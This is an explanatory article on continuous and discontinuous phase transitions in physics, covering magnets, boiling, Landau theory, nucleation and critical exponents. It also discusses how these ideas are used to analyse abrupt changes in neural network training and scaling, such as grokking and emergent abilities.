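# Continuous and discontinuous phase transitions as a model for sudden changes in neural networks

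## What is a phase transition, and which parts of a neural network are compared with one?

In a phase transition, a system of many interacting parts changes from one kind of large-scale behaviour to another as some outside condition varies. Water boils at 100 °C under ordinary pressure, and iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C, its Curie temperature. The water molecules and iron atoms stay the same; only their collective arrangement changes. Since the late 1980s, researchers have applied the physics of phase transitions to artificial neural networks, which sometimes acquire an ability abruptly as they are trained or made larger.

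### The basic terms, from water and a magnet

A phase is a range of conditions over which a system's large-scale behaviour stays qualitatively the same. The density of liquid water changes by about 4 per cent between 0 and 100 °C, then falls by a factor of roughly 1,600 at the boiling point. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that an experimenter varies from outside. Density is the order parameter, a measured quantity that differs clearly between the two phases. For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, the degree to which the atoms' tiny magnets line up. It is zero above the Curie temperature and grows from zero without a jump below it, so this transition is continuous (second-order). Boiling is discontinuous (first-order) because the density jumps.

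*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) explains where the change comes from using the Curie–Weiss model, a simple magnet of N "spins" that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Every spin interacts with every other, and the energy is lower when they agree. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, a configuration with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), which is called the Boltzmann distribution. Near zero temperature, the spins are almost always in a configuration with the lowest energy, while at very high temperature all configurations are about equally likely.

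Energy is only half of the matter, because some values of the magnetisation arise in far more ways than others. With ten spins, just one configuration has all of them up, while 252 have five up and five down. The logarithm of this count is the entropy. If m is the average spin and s(m) the entropy per spin, the model's free energy per spin, with no outside magnetic field, is

f(m) = −m²/2 − T·s(m),

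and the probability of finding magnetisation m is proportional to e^(−N·f(m)/T). The lowest point of the free energy is therefore the equilibrium state, the one in which a large system settles. Above T = 1 the entropy term dominates and the lowest point lies at m = 0. Below T = 1 there are two lowest points, which solve m = tanh(m/T); at T = 0.5 they lie at about +0.96 and −0.96. The magnet has to end up in one of them.

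### Why a sharp transition needs an infinite system

Physicists strictly define a phase transition as a singularity, a point where the free energy has a kink or a subtler break in smoothness. No finite magnet of this kind has one. Kadanoff (2009) explains why in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. The free energy of the whole system is F = −T ln Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all configurations. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so a finite sum of them does too. Taking the logarithm of a smooth, positive sum and multiplying by −T gives another smooth function, so F has no singularity. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls this conclusion the "extended singularity theorem".

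This argument can fail for an infinite sum. As an idealisation, suppose that a cold magnet's N spins always point the same way, so that only "all up" and "all down" remain. In a magnetic field h, these states have energies −Nh and +Nh, and the average magnetisation is tanh(Nh/T), which is a smooth function of h for every finite N. In a weak field with h/T equal to 0.001, the average magnetisation is 0.001 for one spin, 0.76 for a block of 1,000 spins, and almost 1 for a block of 10,000. The free energy per spin, −(T/N) ln(2 cosh(Nh/T)), is also smooth for any finite N, but as N grows it approaches −|h|, which has a corner at zero field.

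*Statistical Mechanics of Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Phase Transitions* defines the thermodynamic limit as letting the number of particles and the volume grow without bound at constant density. The idea met resistance. Kadanoff relates that the audience at a 1937 meeting could not agree on whether a sum like Z could account for a sharp transition, so the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

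Infinite size makes a singularity possible but does not guarantee one. Hohm shows that in a chain of spins that interact only with their neighbours, the free energy stays smooth even if the chain is infinitely long. Finite systems can still change abruptly in practice. A bucket of water holds around 10²⁵ molecules, and its free energy changes so steeply at 0 °C that nobody could tell the change from a true singularity.

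*Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) describes this argument as widely applicable but not a rigorous theorem, and Kadanoff lists other sources of singularity, such as an infinitely strong interaction. These other sources matter for neural networks because the quantity that goes to infinity there may not be a number of particles.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Large language models, which continue a text by predicting its next word or word fragment (a "token"), have billions of weights.

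Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which at each step computes how the loss would change with each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far the parameters move. Most training programs estimate the direction from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data that is redrawn at every step, so the updates are noisy. Many also apply weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the mini-batches, so any differences between runs that vary only in their seeds are due to chance.

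Training accuracy is the share of correct answers a network gives on the examples used to train it, and test accuracy is the share on examples it was not trained on. If training accuracy is high but test accuracy is low, the network has fitted its training data without generalising. In grokking, test accuracy rises abruptly to match training accuracy, long after the network has fitted the training data.

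How does this resemble a magnet? One common answer puts the parameters in the place of the spins and the loss in the place of the energy. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings. Such a distribution, which statisticians call a Bayesian posterior, weights each setting by how well it accounts for the data and by how plausible it was beforehand. With n training examples and average loss L, the first of these weights is e^(−nL). This is the Boltzmann form again, and more data acts like a lower temperature. A region of similar settings then has a free energy of approximately

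nL + λ ln n + a constant,

where λ measures the complexity of the solutions in that region. Complex solutions pay a penalty because they demand more precisely tuned parameters and so occupy less room, which is the part that entropy plays in the magnet. When n is small, the posterior can favour a simple solution that fits poorly. As n grows, the term nL outgrows the penalty, and the favoured region can switch to a more complex solution with a lower loss.

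### What has been proposed as temperature, magnetisation and size

To complete the comparison, a researcher has to name a control parameter, an order parameter and a size that could in principle grow without limit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly requires any claim that an ability has "emerged" to specify the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the measure of success. The table lists the proposals for four kinds of sudden change.

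| Where the sudden change appears | Control parameter | Order parameter | System size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over training time | Number of training steps; doubtful, since the network need not have settled at any of them | Test accuracy, or the fraction of the weights still active | Modulus of an arithmetic task, in one proposal; no agreed choice |
| Across models of different scale | Number of parameters, amount of data or amount of computation | Score on a test; doubtful, since it depends on the scoring rule | Doubtful: usually the same quantity as the control parameter |
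| As training data or weight decay varies | Number of training examples, or strength of weight decay | Strength of a learned internal pattern | A large factor multiplying the free energy, in one theory; other choices exist |
| As sampling temperature varies | Sampling temperature | Missing from the basic formula | Missing from the basic formula; text length is a candidate |

The proposals for data are the most complete. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network that learns to copy the preceding token through attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly a language model draws on each of the other tokens in a text. The control parameter is the number of training sequences. The order parameters are the strengths of two attention patterns, one spread equally over every position and one focused only on the preceding token. In the theory,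 weight decay acts as a prior preference for small weights, so changing its strength also moves the transition.

In the same theory, a factor Λ plays the role of system size, as N does in the magnet. The probability of an order parameter m is proportional to e^(−Λ·s(m)), where s(m) is now a free-energy-like function of the attention pattern rather than entropy. Fluctuations shrink as 1/√Λ, and the transition becomes sharp only as Λ goes to infinity. Λ is the sequence length multiplied by a factor that controls how far the theory scales down the weights and the noise, not the number of neurons. Lavie and colleagues also require an order parameter to be the quantity on which the probability concentrates as the system grows. Summarising performance is not enough, so a test score cannot be assumed to qualify.

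Studies also differ in the role they give to the amount of training data. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that early work on phase transitions in the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, used the ratio of training examples to weights as the control parameter. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026), which examines how networks behave when parts of them are removed, instead treats the number of training examples as the system size. The amount of data therefore drives the transition in the perceptron work but sharpens it in the pruning study, and in the Bayesian account of Chen and colleagues it does both. None of these choices is a mistake in itself, but results that use different definitions of size are not directly comparable.

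In some cases, the control parameter, order parameter and system size all have clear counterparts in a neural network. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) studies a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher". The control parameter is the training step size, the order parameter is the overlap between student and teacher, and the system size is the size of the weight matrices. As the matrices grow, the measured overlap approaches the value predicted for an infinite system.

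Training time is harder to fit into the scheme. An experimenter can hold a magnet at 700 °C and wait for it to settle, but a network at step 10,000 is usually still changing. It is also unsettled which quantity should serve as the order parameter. Test accuracy is the obvious candidate. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes work by Miller, Zhang and Ganguli, who proposed the fraction of active degrees of freedom among the weights, which falls as training approaches a state where the updates stop.

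*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses an unusual measure of size for networks that grok modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. It uses the modulus, the number at which the sums wrap around, instead of the number of neurons. Its analysis of 350 runs, each with 500 neurons, relates the modulus to the average time of the transition and to how much that time varies between runs. Unlike adding more iron to a block, however, increasing the modulus also changes the task the network has to learn.

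A more basic difficulty with comparisons across scale is that the same variable can be both the control parameter and the size of the system. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which accuracy rose from 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 175 billion. The number of parameters is the control parameter here and also the natural measure of size, though *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) allows two other measures for language models, the amount of training data and the run time. In the magnet, physicists vary the temperature at one size, then repeat the experiment at a larger size to see whether the curve steepens. If scale is both the temperature and the size, there is only one curve and no second one to compare it with. Zhao avoids this by separating the scale of the model from a condition of the task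 at which the curves should sharpen as scale increases.

Sampling temperature looks like the closest match, but its row in the table has the fewest entries. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and a program picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T). Low temperatures favour the top-scoring token, and high ones make the probabilities more equal. Hohm points out that this is exactly a Boltzmann distribution with energy −z. But the formula alone doesn't provide an order parameter or a system size. Each token is chosen from a finite vocabulary, typically around 100,000 tokens, so by the argument about finite sums, the probabilities vary smoothly at every temperature above zero. A true singularity would have to come from something that can grow, such as the length of the text.

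### A singular equilibrium and an abrupt event

Much of the doubt about training time arises because "transition" has two meanings. In the strict sense, a system's equilibrium, the state it would settle into given enough time, changes in a singular way as a control parameter varies. In the looser sense, something changes quickly at a particular moment. For example, water's equilibrium freezing point is 0 °C, but very clean water can stay liquid several degrees below that until a disturbance makes it freeze all at once.

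An abrupt event does not require an equilibrium phase transition. For example, a quantity x might start at one millionth and grow at the rate x(1 − x). It stays below 10 per cent of its final value for about 11.6 units of time, then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in the next 4.4. On a graph this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden onset, although the system is a single equation, without a varying control parameter or a large number of parts.

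Lavie and colleagues studied networks at equilibrium. They trained separate networks on different amounts of data, and the jump they report appears when these networks are compared, not during the training of any one network. They tested the theory by sampling from the equilibrium distribution and by ordinary training, and both sets of results agreed closely with the predictions. For one of the two types of attention, they reported only the training runs that reached the best available solution, because ordinary training can get stuck before reaching it.

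Chen and colleagues give the two uses separate names. A "Bayesian phase transition" is a switch in the region where the posterior is concentrated as the number of examples grows, and a "dynamical transition" is a sudden drop in the loss during a training run. They propose that dynamical transitions have underlying Bayesian ones, and their experiments on a very small network support the link. This remains a hypothesis, so a sudden drop in the loss is not by itself evidence of a phase transition in the strict sense.

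## How does a discontinuous transition differ from a continuous one?

An equilibrium can change in a singular way with a jump (a first-order transition) or without one (a second-order transition). These names go back to a measurement on liquid helium. In 1932, Willem Keesom and colleagues in Leiden found that helium's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given mass by one degree, seemed to jump at about 2.19 degrees above absolute zero. The curve looked like the Greek letter λ, so Keesom's colleague Paul Ehrenfest suggested the name "lambda point". Helium appeared to pass from one liquid phase to another at this temperature, but unlike boiling water, it did not jump in volume or take up extra heat. Ehrenfest widened the idea of a phase transition to cover this case in a short 1933 paper, which Sauer (2016) translates in *A Look Back at the Ehrenfest Classification*.

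### Ehrenfest's classification

Ehrenfest classified phase transitions by how the free energy of a substance at equilibrium varies with temperature and pressure. The first derivative with respect to temperature is minus the entropy, and the first derivative with respect to pressure is the volume, both of which can be measured. The second derivatives give the specific heat, the thermal expansion and the compressibility. The order of a transition is the order of the lowest derivative that jumps. When water boils, the free energy has a kink, so entropy and volume jump and the transition is first-order. At a second-order transition, entropy and volume are continuous but the specific heat jumps.

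The scheme also led to predictions. Two phases have equal free energies everywhere along the line that separates them on a chart of pressure against temperature. A small step along this line must therefore change both free energies by the same amount, which gives the Clapeyron equation,

dp/dT = Q/(T·Δv),

where Q is the heat absorbed and Δv the change in volume. Boiling a kilogram of water takes about 2,257 kilojoules and adds 1.67 cubic metres. The equation then gives 3.6 kilopascals per degree, so a fall of 3.6 per cent in ordinary air pressure lowers the boiling point by about 1 °C. At a second-order transition, both Q and Δv are zero and the equation reduces to 0/0. Ehrenfest applied the same argument to the entropy instead and obtained

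dp/dT = Δc/(T·Δ(∂v/∂T)),

which relates the jump in specific heat, Δc, to the jump in the rate of thermal expansion. Keesom had already derived this relation by another route, and it agreed well with the helium data.

Jaeger (1998), in *The Ehrenfest Classification of Phase Transitions*, recounts that Eduard Justi and Max von Laue at first doubted whether second-order transitions could exist, and that Cornelis Gorter and Hendrik Casimir used an order parameter to show that they occur in superconductors. The more lasting problem was that many transitions did not fit Ehrenfest's classification. In 1944, Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model, a flat grid of spins that interact with their neighbours, and found a derivative that grows without limit at the transition instead of jumping. Experiments in the 1950s showed that helium behaves similarly at its lambda point, so the transition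 that had inspired the classification did not fit it either.

Physicists first extended Ehrenfest's scheme and then, by the 1970s, increasingly replaced it with a division into two classes. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* calls the original "too crude", because a single whole number cannot describe all the singularities a free energy can have. University of Warwick's *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Systems Lecture 13* gives the modern criterion, which is whether the order parameter jumps or stays continuous but still has a singularity. Physicists still use "second-order" to mean "continuous", even where no second derivative jumps.

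The same system can have both kinds of transition. In the two-dimensional Ising model at low temperature, the magnetisation jumps when an external magnetic field changes direction. If the temperature falls while the field stays at zero, the magnetisation grows continuously. A claim about the order of a transition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which control parameter is changing.

### Latent heat and coexistence

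Boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter, and this heat is called latent heat. The University of Oxford's *Phase transitions* (2013) gives the formula L = T·ΔS, where ΔS is the jump in entropy. For a kilogram of water at 100 °C, or 373 degrees above absolute zero, this jump is about 6 kilojoules per degree. Entropy does not jump at a continuous transition, so there is no latent heat. Iron has an unusual specific heat near its Curie temperature, but it releases no latent heat when it cools through that temperature.

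Two phases can also coexist at a discontinuous transition. At 100 °C and ordinary pressure, a kilogram of liquid water and a kilogram of steam have the same free energy, so the two can remain side by side in any proportion. UC San Diego's *Mean Field Theory of Phase Transitions* derives this from the van der Waals model, which treats a fluid as molecules that take up space and attract one another. At low enough temperatures, a fluid of intermediate density can lower its free energy by separating into a dense part and a less dense part.

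Ehrenfest noticed that two phases did not seem able to coexist at a second-order transition, and regretted that he could not better explain this difference from first-order transitions. The order parameter explains it. In iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation, which shrinks to zero as the iron warms to its Curie temperature. At the transition the magnetic phase is therefore identical to the non-magnetic one, so there are no longer two different phases that could coexist.

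### Metastable states, nucleation and hysteresis

Clean water that is still liquid below 0 °C is in a metastable state: ice has the lower free energy, but a barrier separates the two. The barrier comes from the surface of the first small crystal. Suppose that a ball of the new phase with radius R forms inside the old one. If the new phase has a free energy lower by Δf per unit volume, and the boundary costs σ per unit area, then the total change in free energy is

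ΔF(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³Δf.

For a small ball, the surface term is larger and growth raises the free energy, so the ball tends to shrink. Beyond a critical radius of 2σ/Δf, growth lowers the free energy and the new phase can spread. This process is called nucleation, and its barrier height is 16πσ³/(3Δf²).

Random thermal motion has to carry the ball over the barrier. *Dynamics of first order phase transitions* gives a nucleation rate proportional to e^(−ΔF/T), where ΔF is now the barrier height. Close to the equilibrium transition, Δf is almost zero and the barrier is very high. Halving Δf makes the barrier four times as high. If this raises it from 20T to 80T, the exponential factor falls from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This is why pure water does not normally freeze as soon as it cools below 0 °C. Dust helps it freeze because a crystal that forms on an existing surface needs less new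 boundary.

In the van der Waals model, a metastable state can persist only up to a limit called the spinodal. Beyond it, the barrier disappears and even the smallest disturbance grows, so the fluid separates without first forming a droplet of critical size.

A system that can stay in the old phase after the equilibrium transition shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history. A steel magnet that points up, for example, stays that way in a weak downward field and reverses only in a strong one. Turning it back then takes a strong upward field. The width of this hysteresis loop, which is the gap between the two reversal fields, depends partly on how fast the field changes, because a slower change leaves more time for nucleation. A training run that gets stuck short of the best available solution, as can happen in the study by Lavie and colleagues, may be in a comparable metastable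 state. But slow progress across a nearly flat part of the loss can look much the same, so a long delay alone does not show that there is a barrier.

### Landau's free energy and a continuous transition

Lev Landau showed in 1937 how both kinds of transition can arise from a simple formula. Near a transition, the order parameter m is often small, so the free energy can be approximated by its first few powers. University of Lisbon's *The Ginzburg-Landau Theory* explains that symmetry decides which powers appear. In a magnet without an outside field, reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so m and −m must have the same free energy and only even powers remain:

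f(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴ + (v/6)m⁶.

The constant term is missing because it does not affect the location of the minimum. The coefficient r is the control parameter and usually rises with temperature. The signs of u and v determine the shape of the free energy at larger m, and the coefficient of the highest power must be positive, or the free energy would decrease without limit as m grew. For the Curie–Weiss magnet described earlier, expanding the entropy gives r = T − 1, u = T/3 and v = T/5.

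The simplest example has u = 1 and v = 0. At a minimum the slope of f is zero:

rm + m³ = m(r + m²) = 0.

If r is positive, the only solution is m = 0. If r is negative, m = 0 becomes a maximum, and two minima appear at m = ±√(−r). The positive one is at 0.1 when r = −0.01 and at 0.2 when r = −0.04. As r approaches zero from below, both minima approach m = 0, so m does not jump.

This transition is also second-order in Ehrenfest's original sense. The lowest free energy is 0 when r is positive and −r²/4 when r is negative. At r = 0 the two expressions have the same value and slope, but the second derivative jumps from 0 to −1/2. In real magnets the specific heat usually behaves differently, because Landau's expansion ignores the fluctuations that become large near a critical point.

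The same formula also describes the jump that occurs when a magnetic field reverses. A field h adds the term −hm, which makes one of the free energy's two minima lower than the other. According to UC San Diego, for u = 1 the higher minimum remains as a metastable state until the strength of the field reaches 2(−r)^(3/2)/(3√3). This threshold is 0.385 at r = −1, 0.003 at r = −0.04 and zero at r = 0. The line of discontinuous transitions at zero field therefore ends at the critical point, where the two magnetised states merge.

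### How the same formula produces a jump

For a discontinuous transition in r itself, take u = −1 and v = 1. The negative fourth-power term lowers the free energy at moderate values of m, while the sixth-power term raises it again further out. The slope is now zero where

m(r − m² + m⁴) = 0,

so apart from m = 0 the solutions are m² = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − r). The plus sign gives the outer minima, and the minus sign gives the tops of the barriers between them and m = 0. These solutions exist only if r is at most 1/4.

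At the equilibrium transition, the free energy of an outer minimum equals that of m = 0, which is zero. Dividing f(m) = 0 by m² gives r/2 − m²/4 + m⁴/6 = 0. The slope is also zero at an outer minimum, so r = m² − m⁴. Substituting this leaves m²/4 = m⁴/3, which gives m² = 3/4 and r = 3/16. As r falls past 3/16, the equilibrium value of m jumps from 0 to √3/2, or about 0.87. The table shows how the free energy changes as r decreases. Each outer minimum has a mirror image at −m.

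| Value of r | Minima of the free energy | Equilibrium value of m |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/4 | Only m = 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/16 | m = 0 is lowest; the outer minimum is metastable | 0 |
| Exactly 3/16 | m = 0 and m ≈ 0.87 are level | Either |
| Between 3/16 and 0 | The outer minimum is lowest; m = 0 is metastable | From 0.87 to 1 |
| Below 0 | Only the outer minimum and its mirror image | Above 1 |

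Hysteresis is possible between r = 0 and r = 1/4. Suppose r falls slowly and random disturbances are too weak to carry the system over a barrier. The system stays at m = 0 past the equilibrium transition at r = 3/16, until the minimum at m = 0 disappears at r = 0, and then jumps to m = 1. If r rises again, m decreases gradually to about 0.71 at r = 1/4, where the outer minimum disappears and the system drops back to m = 0.

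At r = 3/16, the top of the barrier is at m = 0.5 and its height is 1/96. Since f is the free energy per spin, the whole system faces a barrier of N/96 if all its parts have to change together. At T = 1, the exponential factor is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 spins and 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ for 10,000. Water can change more easily because a crystal can form in one place and then spread. The Curie–Weiss magnet can't change locally in this way, since every spin interacts with every other.

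The lowest free energy also has the kink that Ehrenfest required. It is constant just above r = 3/16 and has a slope of m²/2 = 3/8 just below. If r rises one for one with temperature, the entropy per spin therefore jumps by 3/8, which produces latent heat.

A transition can also be discontinuous because m and −m are not equivalent, in which case the free energy may contain a cubic term. In an example from UC San Diego, the free energy is (r/2)m² − m³/3 + m⁴/4, and the equilibrium value of m jumps from 0 to 2/3 at r = 2/9. The general rule, as given in the University of Lisbon source, is that a cubic term due to a lack of symmetry makes the transition discontinuous. Landau's formula is a good guide to the order of a transition but does not prove it, because fluctuations can make a transition continuous even when the symmetry permits a cubic term. The Lisbon source gives the example of a two-dimensional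 magnet whose units have three equivalent states.

### The tricritical point

In the symmetric formula, the transition is continuous for positive u and discontinuous for negative u. The lines of continuous and discontinuous transitions meet at r = u = 0, the tricritical point. Reaching it requires adjusting two conditions, one to change r and another to change u. The University of Lisbon's example is an antiferromagnet, a material in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. Temperature and a uniform magnetic field affect its transition without directly favouring either of the two alternating spin patterns. Adding a third condition, a field that favours one pattern, reveals three lines of critical points that meet at the tricritical point, which is how it got its name.

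The jump shrinks gradually to zero as u approaches zero from below. With v = 1, its size is √(3|u|/4), and hysteresis is possible from r = 0 to r = u²/4. At u = −0.1 the jump is still 0.27, but the range for hysteresis is only 0.0025, down from 0.25 at u = −1. At u = −0.01 the jump is 0.09 and the range is 0.000025. The barrier shrinks even faster, in proportion to |u|³. A discontinuous transition near a tricritical point can therefore have a noticeable jump with almost no detectable hysteresis, so failing to find a hysteresis loop does not show that a transition is continuous.

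At the tricritical point with v = 1, the minimum for negative r is at m = (−r)^(1/4). The order parameter still starts from zero, but it reaches 0.1 at r = −0.0001. When u = 1 and v = 0, it grows as a square root and reaches 0.1 only at r = −0.01.

### Why appearances can mislead

A continuous transition can still be abrupt. In the example with m = √(−r), the rate of change is infinite at the transition. As r goes from 0 to −1, m rises from 0 to 1, but it reaches 0.1 in the first 1 per cent of that range and 0.5 in the first quarter. An experimenter who measures m only at intervals of 0.1 in r would find 0 at r = 0 and 0.32 at the next point, which looks like a jump. At a tricritical point, the second reading would be 0.56. Course notes from Aberystwyth University point out that an experiment with finite precision in temperature cannot distinguish a vertical drop in the order parameter from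 a very steep one. If the transition is continuous, finer control of r would reveal values of m between the two readings.

A discontinuous transition can look gradual, as when water boils on a stove. A one-kilowatt heater takes about 38 minutes to boil away a kilogram of water already at 100 °C. The total volume of water and steam jumps when plotted against temperature, but it rises in a straight line when plotted against the heat supplied, because each unit of heat turns the same amount of liquid into steam.

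Hempel (2026), in *Continuous and discontinuous realizations of first-order phase transitions*, derives a general rule for such cases at equilibrium. The rule depends on how many of the controlled quantities grow with the size of the system, as volume and amount of material do. If there are fewer of these quantities than coexisting phases, one phase replaces another with a jump. Otherwise, a phase appears or disappears gradually. When water boils at a controlled temperature and pressure, there are two phases but only one such quantity, the amount of water, so the volume jumps. In a sealed pressure cooker, the volume is also fixed, so the water boils over a range of temperatures and its latent heat has no simple definition.

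Hempel notes that the gradual version would count as second-order or higher by Ehrenfest's criterion. It is still first-order in the usual sense, because the cooker contains liquid and steam with clearly different densities, and the share of each changes gradually. An average over the whole container hides the difference in density, so a smooth curve for the average is weak evidence that the underlying transition is continuous.

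The same thing happens if different parts of a system switch at different moments. For example, a material might be made of 1,000 separate grains, each of which jumps from m = 0 to m = 0.87. If impurities spread the grains' switching temperatures evenly over two degrees, the average magnetisation rises steadily across that range. Halfway through, 500 grains are at 0 and 500 are at 0.87, so the average is about 0.43, even though no grain has that value. Similarly, if several training runs with different seeds each improve abruptly but at different steps, their average can rise smoothly.

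## What happens at a critical point?

The higher the pressure at which a fluid boils, the closer its liquid and vapour are in density. At the critical point the densities become equal and the fluid no longer boils. Charles Cagniard de la Tour discovered this in 1822. *Critical phenomena* (2009) describes how he heated a liquid far beyond its boiling point in a Papin's digester, an early pressure cooker, with a flint ball inside. The ball splashed as he moved the vessel, but the sound stopped above a certain temperature. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, credit the first observation to Thomas Andrews instead. Andrews's 1869 experiments on carbon dioxide, which Kadanoff describes in *Theories of Matter* (2010), showed that the difference in density shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at 31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres.

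Ethane's critical point is almost as easy to reach. Douslin and Harrison (1973), in *Pressure, volume, temperature relations of ethane*, put it at 305.33 K (about 32.2 °C) and 48.72 bar. Above that temperature, no amount of pressure makes the gas condense into a separate liquid.

### The end of a line and the Curie point

Physicists use "critical point" both for the end of a line of discontinuous transitions, as in ethane, and for the point where a continuous transition occurs, such as the Curie point of a magnet without a field. In a magnet, these are the same point. Kadanoff's chart of magnetic field against temperature shows a line of discontinuous transitions at zero field that ends at the Curie point. Cooling the magnet without a field takes it through this end point and then along the line, while reversing the field at a low temperature takes it across the line.

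Pelissetto and Vicari match the quantities that describe a fluid to those that describe a magnet. The fluid's density, minus its value at the critical point, corresponds to the magnetisation, and its pressure corresponds roughly to the magnetic field. A magnet's transition line lies at zero field by symmetry, so an experimenter only has to adjust the temperature to reach the critical point. With a fluid, the experimenter has to get both temperature and pressure right, because the boiling line slopes.

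### Opalescence, susceptibility and the correlation length

A sealed tube with the right amount of fluid solves this problem, because the pressure inside follows the boiling line as the tube warms. *Crossing borders in the 19th century and now* (2020) describes a lecture demonstration of this with carbon dioxide. The surface between liquid and gas disappears when the tube is heated to the critical temperature. When the tube cools back towards that temperature, the clear fluid turns milky, an effect called critical opalescence.

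Marian Smoluchowski and Albert Einstein explained the milkiness in 1908 and 1910. Small regions of the fluid constantly become slightly denser or thinner than average, and these fluctuations scatter light. The total scattering is proportional to the compressibility, which measures how much the density changes under a small extra pressure. In a magnet, the corresponding quantity is the susceptibility χ, the change in magnetisation per unit of a weak field. Both become infinite at the critical point. Near it, a fluid compresses so easily that its own weight noticeably changes its density. Douslin and Harrison found that this effect was significant in ethane even in a layer 2 centimetres deep.

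Response and fluctuation measure the same property. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, the susceptibility, which is the response of the magnetisation m to a small applied field, equals the variance of m multiplied by the number of spins N and divided by the temperature T. At T = 2, well above the critical temperature of 1, N times the variance is about 2 in any large magnet. At T = 1, N times the variance grows with the size of the magnet, from about 117 for 10,000 spins to about 1,170 for a million.

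The fluctuations also extend over larger distances. The correlation length ξ is the distance over which they are related. At large enough distances, the correlation between two points falls off roughly as e^(−distance/ξ). In a simple fluid such as ethane, ξ is around 7 nanometres one degree from the critical temperature and over 500 nanometres a thousandth of a degree away. The larger length is comparable to the wavelength of visible light and a thousand times the size of a molecule.

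### Critical exponents

Let t = (T − T_c)/T_c be the relative distance from the critical temperature T_c. Close to the critical point, the order parameter, the susceptibility and the correlation length all follow power laws in t, whose powers are called critical exponents. The table lists these exponents for mean-field theory and for the Ising model in two and three dimensions. Mean-field theory, which includes Landau's expansion, replaces the fluctuating surroundings of each part with their average.

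| Quantity | Power law | Mean-field theory | Two-dimensional Ising model | Three-dimensional Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter, below T_c | (−t)^β | β = 1/2 | β = 1/8 | β ≈ 0.327 |
| Susceptibility | \|t\|^(−γ) | γ = 1 | γ = 7/4 | γ ≈ 1.237 |
| Correlation length | \|t\|^(−ν) | ν = 1/2 | ν = 1 | ν ≈ 0.630 |

To halve the order parameter, an experimenter has to bring the temperature 4 times closer to its critical value if β is 1/2, but 256 times closer if β is 1/8. One per cent below its critical temperature, the Curie–Weiss magnet (β = 1/2) has 17 per cent of its full magnetisation. At the same relative distance, the two-dimensional Ising model (β = 1/8) has 69 per cent, according to the exact formula that Chen Ning Yang published in 1952.

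Experiments had contradicted the mean-field value long before Yang. Johannes van der Waals's theory of fluids gives β = 1/2, while Andrews's data fit a value close to 1/3. *Theories of Matter* reports that Edward Guggenheim found 1/3 again in 1945 for seven fluids. Few people pursued the discrepancy, partly because every theory then available gave 1/2.

Mean-field theory can fail near the critical point because fluctuations there can be larger than the average. With short-range interactions, how badly it fails depends on the dimension. The mean-field exponents are correct above four dimensions, where each part has enough neighbours for their fluctuations to average out. They are also correct if every part interacts with every other, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet. Many neural networks have similarly dense connections, so a theory of them could well produce mean-field exponents, though dense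 connections alone do not guarantee this.

The exponents are related, which makes them easier to test. Pelissetto and Vicari give the relations α + 2β + γ = 2 and α = 2 − dν, where d is the dimension and the specific heat grows as |t|^(−α). In three dimensions the second relation gives α = 2 − 3 × 0.630 = 0.11. Mean-field theory predicts a finite jump in the specific heat instead. Anisimov (2013) recounts in *Fifty Years of Breakthrough Discoveries in Fluid Criticality* how Alexander Voronel and two students measured argon in 1961 and concluded that its specific heat becomes infinite at the critical point. Many physicists doubted the result, but later, more accurate experiments agreed with an exponent of 0.11.

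### Why different materials share exponents

Many fluids and magnets have the same critical exponents, even though they have little in common at the scale of molecules. This is called universality, and *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* defines a universality class as the set of systems that share their exponents. The three-dimensional Ising class contains the liquid–vapour transition, the separation of two mixed liquids, magnets whose spins can point only along one axis, and solutions of soap-like molecules that gather into clusters. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* compares measurements on all four kinds of system and finds that they substantially agree, with small discrepancies. For example, two measurements of the exponent β in fluids gave 0.324 and 0.341.

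The universality class depends mainly on the dimension of space, the range of the interactions and the symmetry of the order parameter. Nickel's atomic magnets can turn in any direction, and *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) gives its γ as about 1.33 instead of 1.24. Even within a class, the critical temperature and the constant in front of each power law differ between materials.

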